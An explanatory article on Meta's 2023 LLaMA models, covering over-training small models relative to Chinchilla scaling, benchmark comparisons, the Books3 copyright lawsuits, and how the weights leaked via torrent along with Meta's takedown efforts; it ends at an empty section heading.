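# Meta's 2023 LLaMA paper: small models trained on more data, and the leak of their weights

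## What Meta trained and how well it performed

LLaMA is a family of four large language models that Meta, the company behind Facebook, released in February 2023. A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Meta offered copies only to researchers who applied for access, but within about a week somebody had put the models on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, and from March 2023 anyone could download them. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLaMA* that a model with 13 billion adjustable numbers scored higher on most tests than OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They had trained the smaller model on far more text than the standard advice recommended. It runs on a single graphics processor (GPU), so many of the people who downloaded it could also use it.

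Those adjustable numbers are the model's parameters, and a model's size is the number of parameters it has. LLaMA-7B has roughly 7 billion. The file that stores their final values is called the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can run or modify the model without involving the developer.

The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm then adjusts each parameter slightly to make the actual next token more likely. The loss measures how far the predictions fall short, so lower is better. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), and is approximately 6 × parameters × training tokens. About two of the six operations are for making the prediction and four are for calculating the adjustments. Running the finished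 model, called inference, requires only the prediction, so it takes about 2 × parameters FLOPs per token. A developer pays for training once but pays for inference as long as anyone uses the model.

A model that has only been through this process is called a base model. It continues whatever text it receives and has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. Developers add those behaviors later by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, chosen dataset. All four models Meta released were base models.

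### The rule that LLaMA set aside

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can use it to train a bigger model or to train on more text. Until 2022 most chose bigger models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and Gopher, from the laboratory DeepMind, had 280 billion, yet each was trained on only about 300 billion tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded that this was a poor use of compute. They trained more than 400 models, ranging from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and looked for the combination of size and data that gave the lowest loss at each level of compute. Three ways of fitting the results gave similar answers, all indicating that size and data should grow in proportion, so that a model twice as large needs twice as many tokens. Earlier research had recommended using a tenfold increase in compute to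 train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text.

To test the prediction, DeepMind used Gopher's compute budget to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on more than four times as much data. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, and models that follow it became known as "Chinchilla-optimal".

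Touvron and colleagues did not dispute the finding, but objected that it accounted only for training costs. Running a model for many users also costs money, and a smaller model is cheaper to run than a larger one that performs equally well, even if the smaller one took more compute to train. As evidence that small models had room to improve, they noted that under the Chinchilla rule a 10-billion-parameter model would be trained on about 200 billion tokens, whereas their 7B model was still improving after a trillion.

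### The models and the training run

The four models differ mainly in size. The compute column below uses the approximation above. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one Nvidia A100, the chip Meta used.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Layers | Training compute (FLOP) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 32 | 4.0 × 10²² | 82,432 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13.0 billion | 1.0 trillion | 40 | 7.8 × 10²² | 135,168 |
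| LLaMA-33B | 32.5 billion | 1.4 trillion | 60 | 2.7 × 10²³ | 530,432 |
| LLaMA-65B | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 80 | 5.5 × 10²³ | 1,022,362 |

The largest model is close to Chinchilla in both size and data, so the departure from the rule really concerns the smaller ones.

Meta's researchers reported that the 65B run took about 21 days, which is consistent with their other figures. Each of 2,048 GPUs processed around 380 tokens per second, or about 778,000 across the cluster. At that rate, 1.4 trillion tokens take 20.8 days, or about 1,023,000 GPU-hours, which is within a tenth of a percent of the figure in the table. Touvron and colleagues estimated that developing the models used 2,638 megawatt-hours of electricity, of which the four final runs in the table used 777. The rest presumably went to experiments and unsuccessful runs.

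LLaMA is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models since 2017. A transformer is a stack of layers, each of which first passes information between tokens (attention) and then processes each token separately (the feed-forward step). Meta made three changes to this design, all of which other developers had already tried.

Pre-normalization makes training more stable by rescaling the input to each of these steps, whereas the original design rescaled the output. LLaMA does this with RMSNorm, which divides a list of numbers by their root mean square. In the feed-forward step, SwiGLU replaces a function that turns negative numbers into zero. It computes two versions of the input, passes one through a smooth curve and multiplies the result by the other, so that the first version controls how much of the second gets through. This takes an extra matrix of parameters, so Meta made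 the layer narrower to compensate. Attention on its own ignores word order, so rotary embeddings rotate the vectors it compares by an angle that grows with a token's position. The result of comparing two tokens then depends on how far apart they are. Meta published no experiment that separates the contribution of each change, so the paper doesn't show how much of LLaMA's performance came from the architecture and how much from the data.

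Most of the training data came from the web. CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages, supplied 67% of the mixture. Meta took five snapshots from 2017 to 2020, removed duplicate lines and non-English pages, and filtered out low-quality text. It also trained a classifier to recognise pages like those Wikipedia cites as references, and discarded the rest. Another 15% came from C4, a separately cleaned version of the same archive, because early experiments had shown that mixing differently processed copies improved performance. Wikipedia in 20 languages, books, and code from GitHub contributed 4.5% each, scientific papers from arXiv 2.5%, and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange 2%. Over the full 1.4 trillion training tokens, Meta used most of this text about once, and Wikipedia and the books a little more than twice.

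### Test scores, by the standards of early 2023

Touvron and colleagues tested the models on 20 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. Some tests were zero-shot, meaning the model received only a task description and the question. Others were few-shot, with up to 64 solved examples in the prompt. Selected scores follow, in percent; a dash means the paper listed no score for that model.

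| Benchmark | GPT-3 (175B) | Chinchilla (70B) | PaLM (540B) | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 60.5 | 83.7 | 88.0 | 78.1 | 85.3 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.0 | 81.8 | 82.3 | 80.1 | 82.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likely continuation) | 78.9 | 80.8 | 83.4 | 79.2 | 84.2 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 70.2 | 74.9 | 81.1 | 73.0 | 77.0 |
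| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 43.9 | 67.5 | 69.3 | 46.9 | 63.4 |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | – | – | 56.5 | 17.8 | 50.9 |

The claim about GPT-3 holds up, though some of the margins were narrow. The 13B model beat GPT-3 on five of the seven common-sense benchmarks that have a GPT-3 score, but its lead on HellaSwag was only 0.3 points. On MMLU it led by three points overall but was slightly behind in science and mathematics. GPT-3 was also nearly three years old by then and, by Chinchilla's standard, had been trained on far too little data for its size.

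The natural comparison for the 65B model is Chinchilla, which is nearly the same size and was trained on the same number of tokens. LLaMA scored higher on all five common-sense tests for which Chinchilla had a result. Meta's researchers wrote that BoolQ was an exception, but their table shows LLaMA ahead there too. LLaMA-65B scored lower than PaLM, a Google model eight times larger, on only two of the common-sense tests, BoolQ and WinoGrande.

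LLaMA-65B did worse on MMLU, where it scored 63.4, four points behind Chinchilla and six behind PaLM. Touvron and colleagues suggest that the model may have trained on too few books and academic papers. Its training set held 177 gigabytes of them, while its rivals had trained on up to two terabytes of books. They add that Gopher, which also had a large supply of books, far outscored GPT-3 on MMLU while doing about as well elsewhere. The explanation is plausible but untested, since nobody trained a second LLaMA with more books. The scores by subject don't settle the question either. In the humanities, where one might expect books to matter most, LLaMA-65B trailed PaLM by its widest margin (15 points) but Chinchilla by its narrowest (under 2).

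Brief fine-tuning on examples of instructions and answers raised the 65B model's MMLU score from 63.4 to 68.9. This didn't add a new collection of books to the training data, so part of the shortfall may have come from how the base model handled exam questions. Chinchilla might have gained as much from the same fine-tuning. Meta ran this experiment only once. The best score it cited for any model at the time, 77.4 for an OpenAI model, was still much higher.

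The smaller margins also call for caution because many of the rival scores came straight from other developers' papers. GPT-3, Chinchilla and PaLM were not public, so Meta could not rerun them under its own conditions. The wording of a prompt, or the way a tester picks the model's answer out of its probabilities, can move a score by a point or more. On TriviaQA, a quiz benchmark, Meta used different questions from GPT-3's and PaLM's testers because the server for the original test set had closed. These differences may account for a 0.3-point lead on HellaSwag, though not for a 17-point lead on BoolQ. The researchers write that LLaMA-65B outperformed Minerva-62B, a Google model with extra mathematical training, on the mathematics benchmark GSM8k. It did so when each model answered every question 100 times and the most common answer counted (69.7 against 68.5), but Minerva was ahead when each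 model gave a single answer (52.4 against 50.9).

Meta also tested the models for some potential harms. To measure toxicity, the researchers had each model complete about 100,000 prompts and used an automatic service to score the results from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). The three smaller models averaged between 0.104 and 0.107, and the 65B model averaged 0.128. Asking the models to be polite and respectful lowered the smaller models' scores but raised the 65B model's to 0.141. The researchers concluded that toxicity increases with size, but this conclusion depends heavily on the 65B model because the three smaller models' averages were so close.

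On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common falsehoods, LLaMA-65B gave truthful answers 57% of the time, compared with 28% for GPT-3. On a test of social stereotypes, it scored as slightly less biased than GPT-3 on average (66.6 against 67.2, where higher is worse) but more biased on religion, age and gender. Touvron and colleagues acknowledged that these tests were not enough to understand the models' risks. They did not test whether the models could help with a crime or a cyberattack.

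### "Publicly available" data and the lawsuit over Books3

Touvron and colleagues wrote that they had used only data that was "publicly available, and compatible with open sourcing", whereas GPT-3, Chinchilla and PaLM had all relied on private or undocumented collections. Meta applied this standard to code by keeping only projects under three permissive licences, but the paper describes no such filter for the books. Some came from Project Gutenberg, whose books are out of copyright, and the others came from Books3, part of a public training dataset called the Pile.

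Books3 was publicly available in the sense that anyone could download it. In July 2023 three writers sued Meta in a federal court in California, and Kadrey, Silverman and Golden (2023), in *Complaint*, traced the collection to Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site full of pirated books. According to the complaint, the person who assembled Books3 had confirmed that it held all of Bibliotik, 196,640 books, including many of the plaintiffs' own. Copyrighted books are compatible with open sourcing only if their owners agree to it, and these owners had not, so Meta was wrong to describe its data as compatible with open sourcing.

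The writers sued on behalf of everyone in the United States whose copyrighted work was used to train LLaMA. They made six claims, including that the model and every sentence it produced were unlawful adaptations of their books. In November 2023 Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed everything except the claim that Meta had infringed copyright by copying the books for training. Meta had not asked him to dismiss that claim, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta, 2023* (2026).

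By the time he ruled on that claim, on 25 June 2025, the case had grown to include thirteen authors and the later Llama models. The facts in his ruling, Chhabria (2025), in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, cover much more than Books3. Meta had tried to license books, and its head of generative AI had discussed spending up to $100 million. The talks made little progress, partly because individual authors, not their publishers, usually held the rights. In spring 2023, after the question had reached chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on books downloaded from LibGen, a "shadow library" that offers copyrighted works for free.

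Meta did not deny copying the books but argued that it was fair use, which American law permits without the owner's consent. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was taken, and the effect on its market. Judge Chhabria found that training a language model is a "highly transformative" purpose, because people read novels for entertainment or education and use Llama to edit emails or write code. He regarded the fourth factor as the most important, and rejected the two theories of market harm that the plaintiffs relied on. The first was that Llama could reproduce their text, but even Meta's expert, using prompts designed to extract training data, could not get it to produce more than 50 tokens of any plaintiff's book. The second was that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for AI training, but he held that the law does not entitle authors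 to the market for such licences.

The judge thought a third theory could well have won. Under this theory, a model trained on books can help its users produce endless competing books, which may dilute the market for the originals even if the model copies none of their sentences. But the plaintiffs barely raised the point and offered no evidence of lost sales, while Meta's expert had found no effect on sales after the release of Llama 3. The judge therefore ruled for Meta, and said that these plaintiffs had "made the wrong arguments and failed to develop a record" for the right one.

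Meta's win on training was narrow. The judgment binds only the thirteen authors, since the court had not yet certified a class. The judge also wrote that in many circumstances such training will be illegal without permission. Other judges need not agree with him. Two days earlier William Alsup, of the same court, had dismissed the worry about competing books in a case against the AI company Anthropic, comparing it to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well.

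The ruling also left open whether Meta had distributed the books. BitTorrent by default uploads pieces of a file to other users while it downloads the rest, and the authors say that Meta passed on some of the books this way. In 2026 the judge let them add a claim for contributory infringement, which MLex, a legal news service, describes as based on Meta's having enabled other people to copy the works. In July he refused to let them appeal early against the part of his ruling that covers the downloading itself. He called the issue "a difficult one" but said that the appeals court should receive it with the other questions after a final judgment in one of the Meta cases, according to the order quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Chhabria denies Kadrey book authors’ motion to seek an interlocutory appeal* (2026).

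That will not happen before 2027. The authors' opening brief on the distribution claims is due on 11 December 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc*, and the judge will hear both sides on 25 February. The first trial, set for 3 May, is in a related suit by the publisher Entrepreneur Media, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria moves the first Meta book-piracy trial up to May 3* (2026). In October 2026 Chhabria also took over a suit by the publisher Elsevier and others, and then three more by authors, which are listed in PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria finds the Hobbs, Older and Sheard author suits against Meta* (2026). Any of these plaintiffs can still present the evidence of market dilution that the first thirteen did not.

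## Why train a small model for longer than the scaling law advises

Meta's researchers did not publish a calculation of when a smaller model's lower running costs outweigh its extra training. The amount of extra training varied by model. The Chinchilla rule recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter, while LLaMA-7B had about 149, LLaMA-13B had 77, LLaMA-33B had 43 and LLaMA-65B had 21. Researchers call a model over-trained when its ratio is well above the recommended one, which was clearly true only of the 7B and 13B models. Over-training is different from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones.

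### Why beating GPT-3 proves little

LLaMA-13B's win over GPT-3 is weak evidence for over-training, because GPT-3 had only 1.7 training tokens per parameter. OpenAI used about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOPs to train it, four times what Meta used for LLaMA-13B. Under the Chinchilla rule, the same compute would have trained a model of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

A fair test would compare LLaMA-13B with a Chinchilla-optimal model that used the same compute, data and design. Meta did not train such a model, which would have roughly 25 billion parameters and 510 billion training tokens. A larger LLaMA model stopped partway through its run would not be a fair substitute. Developers gradually lower the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and the loss falls as they lower it. Hoffmann and colleagues found that a copy saved in the middle of a long run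 therefore has a higher loss than a model whose run was planned to end at that point.

### When the extra training pays for itself

Without that comparison, the argument has to rest on a formula. Hoffmann and colleagues proposed that a model with N parameters and D training tokens reaches a loss of

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, since text is never completely predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by its limited training data. Because the terms add up, a developer can at least partly make up for a smaller model with more data.

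DeepMind used the formula to find the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned the problem round. They fixed the loss and looked for the model that reaches it with the least compute over its whole life, which means minimizing

6·N·D_train + 2·N·D_inference

Here D_inference is the number of tokens the model will process for its users over its lifetime, including both prompts and answers. Legal thresholds based on training compute cover only the first term. A smaller N reduces the compute needed for each token of use, but D_train must then rise to keep the loss the same. The developer also has to guess the demand before training starts.

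*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula to DeepMind's results and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these coefficients, the formula predicts a loss of 1.817 + 0.184 + 0.085, or about 2.087, for LLaMA-7B. The model that reaches the same loss with the least training compute is more than twice as large.

| | LLaMA-7B | Chinchilla-optimal equivalent |
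|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6.7 billion | 15.4 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.0 trillion | 305 billion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4.0 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²² |
| Compute per token of use (FLOP) | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | 3.1 × 10¹⁰ |

Training LLaMA-7B takes an extra 1.2 × 10²² FLOPs, but each token of use then saves 1.7 × 10¹⁰, so the extra compute is recovered after about 0.7 trillion tokens. At five billion tokens a day, that would take less than five months. If people run about 3.2 trillion tokens through it, LLaMA-7B needs less compute for training and use combined than any other possible model of its quality. With more use than that, an even smaller model trained for even longer would need less.

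These figures are rough. Besiroglu and colleagues didn't have DeepMind's raw results, so they reconstructed 240 training runs from the positions and colors of dots in a published chart. The standard error on B is 1,293, more than half its value. The formula also describes DeepMind's data and design, which differed from Meta's.

That difference probably matters for the comparison with GPT-3. From size and token count alone, the formula predicts a slightly lower loss for GPT-3 (2.01) than for LLaMA-13B (2.05), yet LLaMA-13B did better on most tests. The formula is less reliable for models trained on very little data for their size, such as GPT-3. But if it is roughly right, LLaMA-13B did better partly because of better data or a better design, as well as the number of tokens.

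These estimates depend heavily on the coefficients used. With the rounded values DeepMind originally published, LLaMA-7B's equivalent would be a 9.5B model trained on 677 billion tokens, and the break-even point would fall to 0.3 trillion. But this supposedly optimal model has 71 tokens per parameter, which contradicts Chinchilla's own ratio and DeepMind's other two methods of estimating it.

Besiroglu and colleagues traced the problem to two mistakes. DeepMind's fitting program stopped before it found the best coefficients, because it averaged the errors across training runs instead of adding them up. DeepMind then rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in its paper, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens because D is so large. Undoing the rounding alone moves LLaMA-7B's equivalent only to 11.4 billion parameters and about 530 billion tokens, so the unfinished fit mattered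 too. The refitted formula agrees with the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested the original analysis under various changes and also confirmed its guidance.

Sardana and colleagues used coefficients close to DeepMind's originals, so their results contain the same error. Their table lists a "Chinchilla" model of 70 billion parameters with 4.26 trillion training tokens, three times as many as the real one had. In their main example, a developer wants the quality of a Chinchilla-optimal 13B model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens in use. Training a 7B model for longer instead saves 17% of the total compute. The refitted coefficients strengthen their argument in this case, raising the saving to about 28%, because both models need less training and use accounts for more of the total compute.

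Counting FLOPs also understates the cost of running a model. During training, a GPU can process many tokens at once and reach perhaps half its peak speed. When a model answers a request, it generates one token at a time, and Sardana and colleagues assumed that the GPU then reaches only 1% of its peak. They also assumed cheaper GPUs for inference, 8-bit weights, and requests averaging 70 input tokens and 215 output tokens. On these assumptions, a Chinchilla-style 70B model that serves 2 trillion tokens uses only 1.3% more FLOPs than the alternative that minimizes compute, but costs 36% more than the alternative that minimizes cost. LLaMA-7B would recover its extra training cost after serving about 50 billion tokens. Utilization of 1% is low and typical of servers that handle few requests at once, so the break-even point for a busy service is probably between 50 billion and 700 billion tokens.

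Small models also need less memory. At 16 bits per parameter, LLaMA-7B's weights take up about 13 gigabytes, while its 15.4B equivalent would need 31. Someone with one GPU or a laptop may be able to run only the smaller model. They also benefit more than the formula suggests, because Meta has already paid for the training.

### How far developers have taken it

The formula and the break-even point assume that a small model keeps learning at ratios far above 20 tokens per parameter. DeepMind had mostly tested ratios below 100. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters to test higher ratios. The loss kept falling throughout, and average scores on a large set of benchmarks kept rising.

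Only the 150-million-parameter model was trained on as many as 10,000 tokens per parameter. The 2.5B model stopped at 500, and the 6B model had just one run, at 20. LLaMA-7B's ratio of 149 is well within the tested range, but the models tested at such ratios were smaller.

When the researchers fitted the formula only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated the gains from longer runs. Adding those longer runs to the fit flattened the curve, but no version of the formula matched the 150-million-parameter model's longest runs well. A developer who relies on the standard formula will therefore expect too much from very long training.

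Developers have nevertheless trained small models on much more data than LLaMA used. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, 15 times as many as LLaMA-7B. Some smaller open models have even higher ratios of tokens to parameters. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025), Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping studied several of them, including SmolLM3 from Hugging Face and OLMo 2 1B from the Allen Institute for AI. The ratios below use rounded model sizes for every model after LLaMA.

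| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| LLaMA-7B (2023) | 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 149 |
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 7 billion | 2 trillion | about 290 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | about 1,900 |
| SmolLM3 (2025) | 3 billion | 11 trillion | about 3,700 |
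| OLMo 2 1B (2025) | 1 billion | at least 4 trillion | about 4,000 |

The extra training compute needed to match a larger model rises steeply as a model shrinks. Using the refitted coefficients, the blog Educating Silicon calculated that a model half the Chinchilla-optimal size needs 26% more training compute to reach the same loss. A model a quarter of the optimal size needs 4.6 times as much, and one a fifth of the size needs about 15 times as much. By the same formula, Llama 3 8B matches a 34B model trained on about 640 billion tokens, but takes 5.5 times as much compute to train. It would have to process about 11 trillion tokens in use to make up the difference, and more if the formula overestimates the benefit of long training runs as much as Sardana and colleagues found.

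The formula also implies a minimum model size. More data shrinks only the term B/D^β, so if A/N^α alone exceeds the penalty a developer will accept, no amount of text is enough. With the refitted coefficients, the minimum is about 15% of the Chinchilla-optimal size; an earlier estimate was about 30%. Sardana and colleagues write that they found no evidence for such a critical size because their losses never stopped falling. But a loss can keep falling forever without reaching a particular target, so their result doesn't rule out a minimum.

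Newer ways of using models make inference a larger part of total compute. Reasoning models generate long drafts before they answer, and some systems generate many answers to the same question and choose among them. All of those tokens count toward D_inference. Sardana and colleagues considered only one pass per query. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) extends the calculation to many samples per query, accounting for both the compute they use and how much they improve the answer, and concludes that overtraining is then compute-optimal.

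Larger models can gain more from repeated attempts. Touvron and colleagues found that choosing the most common of 100 answers on the mathematics test GSM8k raised LLaMA-65B's score by 19 points but LLaMA-7B's by only 7, from 11.0 to 18.1. The 7B model barely matched the 13B model's score from a single attempt (17.8), and used about 50 times the compute. A small model therefore saves less compute if it needs many more attempts, or much longer reasoning, to reach the same answer.

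### Whether over-trained models are harder to modify

The calculations so far treat two models with the same loss as equally good. But most people change a base model before using it. They fine-tune it to follow instructions, or they quantize it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory. Several studies suggest that these changes degrade a model more if it was trained for a long time.

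In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, an earlier Allen Institute model, taken from different points in its training. They used the same instructions for every copy and the learning rate that worked best for each. Before fine-tuning, the copies trained on more text were always better. Afterwards, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens did about 3% worse at following instructions than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on a test of science questions. Its overall performance was about the same as that of a copy trained on 1.5 trillion. The researchers call this "catastrophic overtraining", though the losses were small.

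They also learned more about the cause by adding random noise to the weights of much smaller models. The same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer, and eventually the extra damage outweighed the gains from the extra training. They proved why this happens in a simplified linear network, which learns the patterns in its data one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Noise disturbs every pattern the network has learned. If the noise has variance γ² and the network has width d, learning another pattern makes the disturbed network worse once the pattern's strength falls below 2dγ².

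This is a weak argument against LLaMA. The damage to OLMo-1B appeared beyond 2.5 trillion tokens, or about 2,500 per parameter. Springer and colleagues did not see it in 7B models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, which is roughly 430 per parameter and nearly three times LLaMA-7B's ratio. The damage could matter for models like SmolLM3, but it is not known whether models larger than OLMo-1B show it at ratios as high as OLMo-1B's.

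The number of tokens may not be the main cause, either. In the OLMo-1B run the learning rate fell as training went on, so the later copies had both seen more tokens and trained at a lower learning rate. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, separated the two effects using SmolLM3, whose developers kept the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowered it only at the end. The model's sensitivity to noise stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose sharply when the rate fell. The loss of general ability in fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

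Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational and that most of their models had only 1 to 3 billion parameters. Springer and colleagues had also tried to control for the learning rate, by training small models from scratch and lowering the rate to zero in every run. Sensitivity still increased with the number of tokens, so the learning rate is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Fine-tuning with smaller steps is still a partial remedy. Rofin and colleagues found that it preserved more of a model's general ability, even when they trained the model to the same loss on the new data. Springer and colleagues warn, however, that steps that are too small can leave the model worse at the new task.

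*Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 465 training runs, using models of 30 to 220 million parameters and up to 26 billion tokens. Quantizing the finished models increased their loss, and this increase grew roughly as a power of the number of tokens per parameter and exponentially as the number of bits fell. At high ratios of tokens to parameters and low precision, further training made the quantized model worse even though it improved the original. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reports the same pattern in Pythia, a family of open models. In Pythia, the increase in loss grew with the number of tokens to the power 0.53, so training on ten times as much text made the increase about 3.4 times as large.

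Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues dispute that training on more text is what increases quantization error. They quantized hundreds of copies saved during the training of open models, which had up to 32 billion parameters and were trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. In SmolLM3, the error from 4-bit quantization barely changed over some 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, then rose sharply once the rate began to fall. They then trained 160-million-parameter models on between about 10 and 100 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate at the end of each run, and all had a similar quantization error. When they repeated Kumar and colleagues' experiment with the original gradual decline in learning rate, the error grew with the amount of text. With a constant rate and a late drop, it grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model and stayed level in a 160-million-parameter one.

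This is good evidence that developers can train a model for a long time without making it much harder to quantize, if they choose the learning rate with that in mind. LLaMA's learning rate declined gradually to a tenth of its peak, the kind of schedule under which Kumar and colleagues saw the error grow. Outsiders can't easily check whether that happened to LLaMA, because Meta released only the weights from the end of training.

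## How the weights leaked and what people built with them

From 24 February 2023 anyone could download LLaMA's inference code, but the weights came under a separate noncommercial research licence. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company would decide case by case whether to give the weights to academics, people in government and civil society organizations, and industry research laboratories. Applicants filled in an online form, and those Meta approved received a download link.

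Meta had been less careful three months earlier with Galactica, a language model trained on scientific texts. It put a public demo online and let anyone download the model. Scientists objected that Galactica cited papers that did not exist and wrote about the benefits of eating crushed glass, and Meta took the demo down after three days. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) traces the restrictions on LLaMA to this episode. When someone asked Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, why LLaMA was not open to all, he replied that the last time "people threw vitriol at our face". In VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica*, Joelle Pineau, who helped lead Meta's AI research, said the lessons had gone into the next generation of models. In its announcement, Meta instead said the restrictions were meant to prevent misuse.

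### From an application form to a public torrent

On Friday 3 March, a week after the announcement, somebody posted a torrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* dates the post to Thursday evening, Indian time, and gives the user name as "llamanon". Someone then opened a pull request (a proposal to change a project's files) in Meta's LLaMA repository on the code-hosting site GitHub. They asked Meta to add the torrent link in order to "save bandwidth", and included the link to Meta's application form, apparently as a joke about the approval process.

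Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who had earlier compiled Books3, began downloading the torrent and expected it to take more than 16 hours. While he waited, he looked through the files that had already arrived and found a working link to Meta's own servers. Downloading from there was so fast that he was experimenting with LLaMA within about half an hour. He announced the link on Twitter, and Meta shut it off within two hours. He published his account of this under his user name, shawwn (2023), as the transcript of an interview with The Verge.

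Presser then copied the files to Cloudflare's storage service and changed his download script, llama-dl, to fetch them from there. He chose Cloudflare because it did not charge for downloads. At nine cents per gigabyte, a typical price at large cloud providers, each full copy would have cost him about $21. He assumed that thousands of people used the script, but he had no count.

His download is also good evidence that the torrent was genuine. BitTorrent programs check each piece of a file against a fingerprint calculated from its contents. According to shawwn's note in the repository, when Presser opened his copy in one of these programs, the program began sharing the files immediately, so they were identical to those in the torrent.

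Presser believed the leaker was someone Meta had approved, not an employee. Meta sent download links to approved applicants, and the leaker had left one in the torrent. But the link shows only that the files probably passed through the application system, since an employee might have had access to such a link or an applicant might have passed theirs on. Presser also thought Meta could match the link to a name, though he was guessing at how its records worked. News coverage that week identified the leaker only by user name, and Meta's public statement named nobody.

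Meta did not deny the leak in that statement, which appears in full in Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. It acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. It also said it would continue its open research (Guzman, 2023, *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate*).

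### Why Meta could not take the files back

On 6 March Meta asked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to remove copies of the weights that users had uploaded, and Hugging Face complied. (Vice quoted a notice of this kind but said the repository was on GitHub.) In a copyright notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) demanded that GitHub remove Presser's llama-dl script. Meta said that most of the script's forks, the copies made by other users, infringed to the same extent. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

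That number makes the takedown look more effective than it was. Llama-dl was a script that downloaded the weights from elsewhere, so removing it made the files harder to find but did not delete them. GitHub also had no control over the torrent. Copyright notices work against companies that host files because American law protects a host from liability for its users' infringements only if it removes material when the owner complains. A torrent doesn't need a host because its users supply the files to each other, so Meta would have had to find all of them to stop it.

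The licence still had some effect on people with something to lose. Presser warned readers that they should expect to hear from Meta's lawyers if they charged for access to LLaMA. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that the model was now "in the worst place of all", relatively closed to the general public but accessible to any malicious actor who looked for it. The Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) later asked Meta how it had assessed that risk.

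It was also unclear whether Meta had any copyright to enforce. The user behind the repository filed a counter-notice arguing that the material did not qualify for copyright protection, and GitHub restored it. Meta apparently took no further legal action, according to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, which summarizes a Business Insider report. Neither the removal nor the restoration settled the copyright question, because GitHub mainly checks that notices meet the minimum legal requirements and leaves their merits to the parties, according to its *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*. Under the law, once a user objects, the host restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues.

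American copyright law requires a human author and some creativity. The Supreme Court held in 1991, in a case about telephone directories, that hard work and expense are not enough. This is a problem for any claim by Meta to copyright in LLaMA's weights, because an algorithm set their values. Meta could reply that its researchers selected the training data and designed the model, and that the weights express those choices. It could also point out that copyright covers compiled programs, although a machine writes the final file. But a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, while people outside Meta wrote most of LLaMA's training text.

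Meta's licence could bind applicants who accepted its terms, but Meta could not easily rely on it against people who downloaded the weights by torrent, because they may never have agreed to it.

Plagiarism Today notes that many people found it ironic for Meta to claim copyright in a model it had trained on other people's copyrighted works. Legally, though, Meta can argue without contradiction that copying those works was fair use and that it holds copyright in its model.

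### Fitting the models onto ordinary computers
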